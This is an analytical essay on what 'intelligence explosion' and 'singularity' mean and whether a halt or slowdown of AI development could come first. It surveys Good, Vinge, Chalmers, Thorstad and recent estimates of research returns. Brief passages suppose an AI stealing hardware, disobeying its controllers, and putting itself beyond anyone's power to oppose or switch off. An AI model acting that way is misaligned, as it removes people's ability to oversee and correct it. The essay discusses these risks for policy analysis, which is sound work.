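# What "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" mean, and whether a halt or slowdown could come first

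## Where the two terms come from and why their meaning matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones, so that progress speeds up greatly. The technological singularity, often called just "the singularity", is an older and broader term for a break in human history caused by technology. Most writers who use either term expect the process to end in superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They disagree about which part of the process the terms refer to. Some mean the arrival of superhuman machines. Others mean a sharp rise in the pace of progress, growth so steep that a mathematical model of it reaches infinity on a specific date, or the loss of any human ability to stop the process.

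The definition of "intelligence explosion" matters when people ask whether they can stop or slow AI development before one happens. A campaigner and a civil servant could accept the same facts and forecasts but disagree about how much time is left. The campaigner might date the explosion from when AI systems start doing a large part of AI research, and think the chance to act has nearly gone. The civil servant might date it from when nobody can switch off the leading system, and think several years remain. Arguing about treaties and how fast governments move won't settle their disagreement, because they have different dates in mind.

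### How the terms arose

The word "singularity" came into this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. It is Ulam's paraphrase, but later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does.

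The term "intelligence explosion" has a separate origin in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, used the phrase for what would follow once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. He favored building such a machine early, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, traces Good's "explosion" back to 1959. It also reports that von Neumann told an audience in 1949 that machines which build machines could, above a critical size, produce ever more complex offspring in an "explosive" way. Proposals for a halt are older than either term. The same timeline begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who wanted people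 to destroy every machine before machines became their masters.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that humans would soon create minds greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry, and Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the column as his first attempt at the subject in print. He was concerned partly because he could no longer write plausible stories about the far future. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he again explained that he chose the word because it is impossible to know anything beyond that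 point.

By the time of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) had shifted his emphasis to superhuman intelligence, which he treats as the essence of the singularity. He remarks that von Neumann seems to have had only normal progress in mind. He also thinks nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation confers such an advantage that outlawing it would only ensure that somebody else achieves it first.

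Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* used the word differently. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, the singularity is a future *period* in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) explains. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. When a particular method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045. Because no single machine or laboratory matters much in this account, it is hard to say what a halt would target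 other than technology in general.

### Three schools, and a quarrel about economic growth

By 2007, people used "singularity" in all of these senses. In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these discussions into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's accelerating-change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from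 the past. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do, just as you would have to play chess at the computer Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigns Good and himself, holds that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process then runs at the speed of transistors until it produces superintelligence.

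The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. For example, someone might forecast 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the event-horizon school, which holds that the future past that point can't be predicted, and the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste", and confusing them does real harm when the subject is a deadline. A government could plan a halt by the calendar if progress followed a smooth curve, but not if a self-improvement loop took off at a threshold, since the curve before the threshold may look quite ordinary.

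Six years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also insisted that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, which many people by then called a singularity. His example of such a speed-up is a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson imagined software copies of human brains that would let anyone with computers turn them into skilled workers, and calculated that the world economy might then double in a matter of months. But nobody in the model is smarter than existing humans or invents a smarter mind.

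Yudkowsky explained what he meant with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in December 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could stop the reaction because he understood the physics rather than just assuming the past trend would continue.

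Yudkowsky then let *k* stand for the return on thinking that goes into better thinking, and described three outcomes:

- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). An AI that spends an amount of work *w* on improving itself gains only about log(*w*), and the gains from reinvesting that soon shrink to nothing.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth rises with it. The upheaval has no precedent, but people have some chance to react.
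- **Explosion** (immediate *k* well above 1). An AI improves its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, on short timescales and without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium, and he concedes that each scenario brings in many extra assumptions and that the real positions lie along a spectrum. So the scheme doesn't show that an explosion is likely, but it does show why distinguishing an explosion from economic growth matters for a halt. Combustion and explosion both count as "AI speeding things up", but only combustion leaves people much time to respond.

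Recent usage has moved partly back towards speed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, defines an explosion as rapid and accelerating AI progress and distinguishes the types by what has to improve to sustain it. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each round means training a new model, and Forethought thinks it will probably be automated first. Chip production has the longest delays, since each round means building factories. All three types depend on compute, the computing hardware and processing that developers use to make and run AI systems. If better software is enough to sustain an explosion on existing chips, a ban on new chip factories would not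 affect the software loop.

### Nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected a longer list of meanings of "singularity" from the literature. He regards accelerating change, intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon (Vinge's opaque future) as the major groupings. The list also includes self-improving technology in general, where better tools speed up the making of tools, and the mere emergence of superintelligence. He uses "phase transition" for a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until the system breaks into a crisis. The inflexion point is when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. The last meaning is infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people find plausible.

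Superhuman machine intelligence and accelerating progress can occur separately. In Sandberg's example, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The line eventually crosses the human level, so superhuman machines exist even though progress never accelerated. (The crossing may still feel sudden, because people are poor at noticing differences between levels of intelligence far below their own.) Hanson's economy accelerates enormously without any superhuman mind. Somebody who waits for one as a sign of the other could therefore miss what they are looking for.

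Sandberg adds that any of the meanings may be local, with one group racing ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving together. The event may also unfold over anything from the timescale of computers to that of history, and writers disagree about whether the term refers to the point, the process or the long trend. Only some of these meanings could be used to set a deadline. A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting, so no one could certify that the world had reached it. The inflexion point is visible mainly in retrospect, and Yudkowsky had already objected that it is a definition without an argument.

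Some critics would give up on the word "singularity". According to *The technological singularity definition* (2016), accounts of it conflict so badly that people have come to doubt whether it means anything. AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much. I see little gain in using it less if they use "intelligence explosion" with the same range of meanings.

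### Asking what a halt would be for

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps even more. A company whose AI systems write the training software for their successors already has an early form of it, even if no program rewrites its own code. It can also be gradual. AISafety.info distinguishes it from a "hard takeoff", an abrupt transition to superintelligence, and cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

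In AI policy, a halt is an agreed or enforced stop to a defined kind of development, with no fixed end date. A pause lasts for a set time or until a condition is met, such as developers passing a safety test. A slowdown lets development continue but limits its pace, for instance by capping the compute used for each new model.

Anyone who claims that one of these must come, or cannot come, "before the explosion" owes an answer to three questions:

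1. What marks the onset, the moment at which the event has begun?
2. What would a halt have to stop in order to prevent it?
3. Is there a usable period beforehand, in which the danger is clear enough for people to act and enough time remains for the action to work?

An invented timeline shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose governments agree on a halt in January of year 3, and that without it events would have run as follows.

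| Date | Event | Who would date the explosion from here | The halt comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | AI writes most of the code for AI research | People who mean any substantial AI contribution to building AI | 22 months late |
| June, year 3 | AI does all AI research | People who mean the arrival of superhuman machines, if these systems are also superhuman in other fields | 5 months early |
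| December, year 3 | AI progress runs ten times faster than in year 1 | People who mean a sharp rise in pace | 11 months early |
| August, year 4 | Nobody can any longer oppose one of the systems | People who mean the loss of control | 19 months early |

The table has no row for infinite growth because no real quantity becomes infinite. Someone who fitted a runaway curve to these events might calculate that it goes vertical in year 5, and would then think the halt came at least two years early.

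The order of the rows is a guess. A tenfold speed-up could come while people still do part of the research. People could also lose control of AI before research is fully automated. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce leaps in capability large enough to pre-empt recursive self-improvement. The August event could then come before the June one, and a government waiting for fully automated research before it acted would act too late.

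## Superhuman machines as the defining event

Some people define an intelligence explosion by the arrival of superhuman machines. This definition depends on the level of ability machines reach, regardless of how fast they reach it. I. J. Good first argued that reaching this level would start a runaway process, and most later versions of the argument try to fill its gaps.

### Good's argument

Good starts from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then argues:

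1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

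Later writers often leave out the condition in Good's last step, that the machine be docile. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage but stops just before the condition. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a web copy of his NASA symposium paper, keeps it. The explosion doesn't depend on the condition, since a disobedient machine could design better machines just as well. But people can rely on the machine afterwards only if it is docile. Good also expected the machine to explain how to control it, so in his plan control comes after construction, which fits his preference for building the machine early. Someone who wants a halt until researchers have solved the control problem wants the opposite order. Vinge thought the hope of docility was misplaced, because such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

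The step to an explosion has two gaps. First, a machine that *could* design better machines might not do so, perhaps because its owners forbid it. Second, Good compares the machine with one person at a time, although large teams build AI systems. A machine could outdo every engineer at a laboratory individually and still design worse systems than the laboratory as a whole, though running thousands of copies of the machine might make up the difference. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by mostly Google DeepMind researchers, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. Anyone who adopts this higher standard may date the arrival of superintelligence years later than Good would.

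### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The paper defines these terms, although a listener at one of Chalmers's talks complained in a piece for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, that he refused to define them. Chalmers claims that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after and AI++ soon after that, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each claim.

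Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. His argument could therefore hold even if the people living through the change never noticed an explosion. However, in a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he defines a singularity as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

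Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reject both by claiming that the brain does something no artificial system could copy, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than one half.

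The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may have the same limitation, because past a certain point a better simulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If human-level AI comes from machine learning, its developers will already have most of what they need to build AI+.

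Chalmers argues by induction that AI+ would lead to AI++. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some percentage, such as 10%, and every system can build a successor that is better by at least the same percentage, the chain eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The crucial assumption is his *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the chain reaches superintelligence in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

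Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a general quantity called intelligence, which some critics think doesn't exist. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can make systems that program better still. If other abilities rise along with that one, they explode too. Which abilities would rise is an open question, but Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

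In this version, a system could be well below human level overall but good enough at improving itself to reach AI, then AI+, then AI++. Chalmers isn't sure that such systems will exist, but if they do, a rule that applies only from human level upwards would take effect too late.

### A successful halt is an exception that Chalmers allows

Chalmers uses *defeater* to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which he says might use legal, financial or military means. A deliberate halt therefore counts as a defeater. If governments imposed one and it held, Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, because he claims only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. His argument therefore cannot prove that a halt must fail.

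He defines "defeater" narrowly so that the conclusion doesn't become trivial. If the proportionality thesis were false, for example, that would be a flaw in the argument rather than a defeater.

Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or a motivation to prevent it. But he finds it far from obvious that anything will stop it, and he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The view of one group in 2010 or earlier is weak evidence about how a government would act if such a machine were close.

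An AI+ system might itself decline to create a successor, either because its designers built it that way or because it recognises that a successor would be against its interests. It might also be able to prevent other systems from going further. But if the first AI+ places great value on creating still greater AI, Chalmers thinks a singularity may well become inevitable. A government's plan to halt only after the first AI+ exists therefore depends on what that system values.

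### Vinge's threshold and the failure of prediction

Vinge put the threshold in the same place as Chalmers's AI+, but he saw four ways to reach it. Engineers might build superhuman computers, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI. A halt to AI training would let much of the work on amplification continue, so it would postpone Vinge's singularity only if AI were the fastest route.

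Vinge calls a human-level mind that runs a million times faster than a brain "weakly superhuman", but Chalmers wouldn't count it as AI+, because he doesn't count speed as intelligence. Vinge had some sympathy for that view, since he doubted that a dog's mind could reach any human insight even after running for a thousand years. But a team of fast minds could do decades of AI research in an afternoon, so someone deciding when to call a halt would be unwise to ignore it, even if none of its members is smarter than the smartest humans.

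Vinge isn't entirely consistent about what defines the event. He writes that the essence of the singularity is superhumanity, and a few paragraphs later that it is the "intellectual runaway". If a superhuman machine existed but couldn't improve on itself, the singularity would have happened by the first statement but not the second.

The event-horizon school bases its definition on another of Vinge's claims, that the singularity is a point at which we must discard our old models of the world. But unpredictability isn't enough to define a singularity, because the stock market and the weather are unpredictable too. History also includes many changes that hardly anybody foresaw. Few people in the 1440s could have described a society in which nearly everyone reads, but the spread of literacy took centuries and nobody calls it a singularity.

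Markets and weather surprise us within limits we know. A forecaster can't tell you whether it will rain on a particular day next spring, but can tell you that it won't be hot enough to boil the sea. Beyond Vinge's threshold we would lose those limits too, and couldn't even say whether there would still be people. A defender of the criterion can point to this real difference, but it's one of degree, so it gives no reason to pick one year over the next as the point where prediction fails.

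Prediction also depends on the observer. An ordinary person watching superhuman machines from outside may have no idea what they will do next, but a participant who thinks at their level, whether a machine or an enhanced human, may find the coming year no harder to predict than we find ours. So the ordinary person could reach the horizon before the participant does.

Campaigners for a halt have another reason to avoid the criterion. If nobody can predict anything past the threshold, they can't predict that crossing it would be a disaster. Vinge does allow some prediction, saying that the era after the threshold could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. He thinks people can make better guesses by reasoning about strongly superhuman minds. It makes more sense to treat the failure of prediction as a likely result of superhuman machines, and to date the event by their arrival.

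### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The strongest doubts about this picture concern what happens after machines reach human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about growth.

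Thorstad points out that ordinary exponential growth often isn't fast enough for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would take 20. So most advocates of the explosion hypothesis assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In one example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. Such growth would also have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but people who extended that curve were badly wrong, and demographers now expect it to flatten.

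Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI would do better. He starts from the principle that implausible claims need strong evidence, and he finds sustained growth of this kind very implausible. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up its pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and money. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

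A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much you speed up the rest. Physical limits are another obstacle. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

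Finally, ability seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

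Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in intelligence relatively small, yet it seems to have allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing machines. This objection seems right, because an early success can't show that returns would hold up through 49 generations.

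In a more detailed argument, Bostrom takes the rate at which intelligence grows to be the design effort that goes into AI divided by its *recalcitrance*, the effort each further gain requires. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with the history of computer hardware, supposing that roughly constant effort produced its steady doublings. But the effort grew a great deal, so Thorstad concludes that the same history points to *rising* recalcitrance.

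### What survives the critique

Someone who defines the event as the arrival of superhuman machines can accept nearly all of Thorstad's argument. He disputes a fast climb to a thousand times human intelligence, but a machine slightly better than the best human researcher doesn't require one. Chalmers's argument would also survive some of Thorstad's slower scenarios. Thorstad gives a thousandfold rise in twenty years as an example of growth that is too slow, but that rise would still happen "within decades".

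Chalmers also accepts that physical limits exist, but says human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. Even if returns diminish, he says, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. That prospect would do little to reassure people trying to keep control of the process.

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve. But they add that nobody knows when growth would slow for AI that automates AI research, since such automation has only just begun. This is the best reply to Thorstad's general argument, because if growth levels off only far above human level, an intelligence explosion will still have happened.

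Some evidence also counts against two of Thorstad's points. He suggests that algorithms may already be near their best achievable performance. But Genewein and colleagues collect estimates showing that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and perhaps sixfold a year for modern systems. Thorstad's examples also showed linear growth at best. Genewein and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that performance on many tests has accelerated in recent years, and they infer that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly.

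Neither finding shows whether AI systems could keep up the pace by themselves. Spending on AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same decade, and human researchers did much of the work. So the figures show only that returns haven't collapsed while people put in large amounts of money and labour.

Thorstad draws policy conclusions from his doubts. If runaway profits are less likely, it is less urgent to make AI companies promise in advance to share them. If superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to argue that one system would take over the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must then show that less powerful machines could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, not just cause a financial crash or misfire a weapon. And if the danger is distant, it may be better to leave the work to later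 generations, who will know more and have more money.

If Thorstad is right that an intelligence explosion is improbable, there would be less reason to halt now and more time to halt later. But he does not argue that an explosion is physically impossible, and the advice to wait depends on his view of growth. If he is wrong, a government that waited would discover its mistake when it had the least time to act.

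### Full automation as a different threshold

The machines in Good's argument do all the designing, and some people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" only when a technology's improvement is fully automatic. Genewein and colleagues use it more broadly. They expect full automation to have the largest effects, but they also count AI that selects or creates better training data for the next generation of models, and they think this is plausibly happening already.

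Full automation and superhuman intelligence needn't arrive together. A company's AI systems might do all of its AI research about as well as the people they replaced, so that none of them was AI+. Or a machine might be better than every human researcher while people at the company still chose the projects and approved the results. By the strict usage, that machine's improvement would not be recursive.

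Full automation is an easier threshold for an inspector to check, because finding out whether people still do any of the research is easier than measuring a machine's intelligence. It's also easier to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve each experiment and remain below the threshold indefinitely, with hardly any loss of speed.

A ban on fully automated AI research wouldn't be enough to prevent superhuman machines either. Genewein and colleagues describe three other paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and larger models, a new approach to building AI, and large groups of AI systems that together can do what none could do alone.

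### What a halt would have to stop, and when

If superhuman machines are the defining event, the explosion begins, at the earliest, when a machine exceeds the most intelligent human, and everything before that is preparation. In practice the line is blurred because AI systems don't improve evenly. Among recent AI achievements, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They also think many intellectual tasks may still need people. Good required a machine that was far better than humans at everything, so by his standard the event hasn't begun. By a much narrower test, based only on the ability to build better AI, the onset might come sooner.

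To prevent the event, a halt must stop work on systems that can't yet start an intelligence explosion and may not be dangerous in themselves. Their developers will be able to say truthfully that these systems are useful and have done none of the things people fear. Freezing the most capable system would not be enough. If developers made it by a method that can be extended, the halt must also cover further training and better algorithms, or they will build its successor anyway.

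There may be years in which such a halt could work, but nobody knows how many, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Large steps between generations make a halt even harder to time. Suppose that developers could score their systems on a single scale, that an explosion becomes possible at 100, and that each new generation adds 30 points. A company whose best system scores 80 would have to stop there, before anything had gone wrong, because its next system would score 110.

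Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 70 to 130. To be safe, the company has to stop at 50, because a system that scores 80 might already exceed the threshold. If the threshold is actually 130, the halt gives up two generations of systems that could not have started an explosion. Building those systems to find out would mean taking the risk that the halt is meant to avoid.

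## Years of progress in months as the defining event

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a "dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers.

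This definition doesn't require AI to reach any particular level of intelligence, so an intelligence explosion and the arrival of superhuman machines could each happen without the other. It does require AI to cause the acceleration, so it would not count if progress tripled because investors tripled their spending.

The phrase "years of progress in months" doesn't specify an exact speed-up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets the threshold at more than three years of progress in less than one, or slightly over three times the normal pace. Forethought puts the chance that a software-driven explosion would be at least that fast at about 60%. Chan and colleagues illustrate their definition with a tenfold speed-up, at which a year's progress takes about five weeks.

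### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems.

The workforce could be very large. AI systems produce text in units called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that ran for up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, while a leading AI company employs thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

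Older technologies also contributed to their own improvement. Better chips, for example, ran better chip-design software, but people still did most of the designing. AI may take over a larger share of the work, so each software advance would speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven explosion, which needs no new chips and has the shortest delays. Their definition of software includes data and the way a company organises its research, as well as algorithms and code.

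A slower loop also runs through money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this already happens inside AI companies. This loop could in principle accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold the software loop back:

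- Good ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Research needs compute for experiments and data for training, and either could run short.
- People may still have to do some of the tasks, and everything else would wait for them.
- Some steps simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, that is as long as two and a half years of progress at the current rate, so a model could be out of date before its training ended.

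Developers might get around the last problem by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Researchers have studied the other frictions more closely, and most of the argument about diminishing returns is about a single number.

### Returns to research effort

The return to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Imagine a company that has a fixed stock of chips and uses AI systems to do all of its research. It has put in 1,000 units of effort so far, and *r* is 2.

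1. The AI systems put in another 1,000 units, which doubles the total.
2. Software efficiency doubles twice, so it is four times as high as before.
3. The same chips can now run four times as many AI researchers.
4. The next doubling of the total takes 2,000 units. That is twice as much work for a workforce four times as large, so it takes half as long.

If *r* is 1, the workforce and the work both double, so every round takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows about 1.4-fold while the work doubles, so each round takes longer and progress slows. This is why the debate centers on whether *r* is above 1.

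Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used staff numbers at AI companies as the proxy for research effort, and measured efficiency mainly by how much less compute a trained model needs to reach the same score. He also lists Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's estimate for chess programs.

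| Source | What it covers | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that gave language models important ideas. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute. Efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year (in logarithmic terms), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as they suggest, inputs grew at about 1.15, and *r* is roughly 0.96.

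The estimates also come from years in which compute grew very fast. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because more chips were available, which would make the true *r* on a fixed stock of chips lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*.

### From *r* to a tenfold speed-up

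Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is software quality, *E* is the amount of research labour, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. They assume that once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

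Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The 17 months start only once AI has fully automated AI research. Nine doublings would require the same chips to do 512 times as much useful work, and nobody knows whether software can improve that far before it reaches a limit. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

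The value of *λ* is a weak point. At 1.40, doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the authors' own observation that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli assumes that *λ* is at most 1, as does Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast.

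A lower *r* matters much more. With *λ* at 1 and Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07, progress still accelerates, but it takes about seven and a half years and 51 doublings to become ten times faster. That would require software about two quadrillion times as efficient as today's. Physical limits would almost certainly stop the acceleration first. So an *r* just above 1 doesn't produce years of progress in months, although people often treat 1 as the line between an explosion and no explosion.

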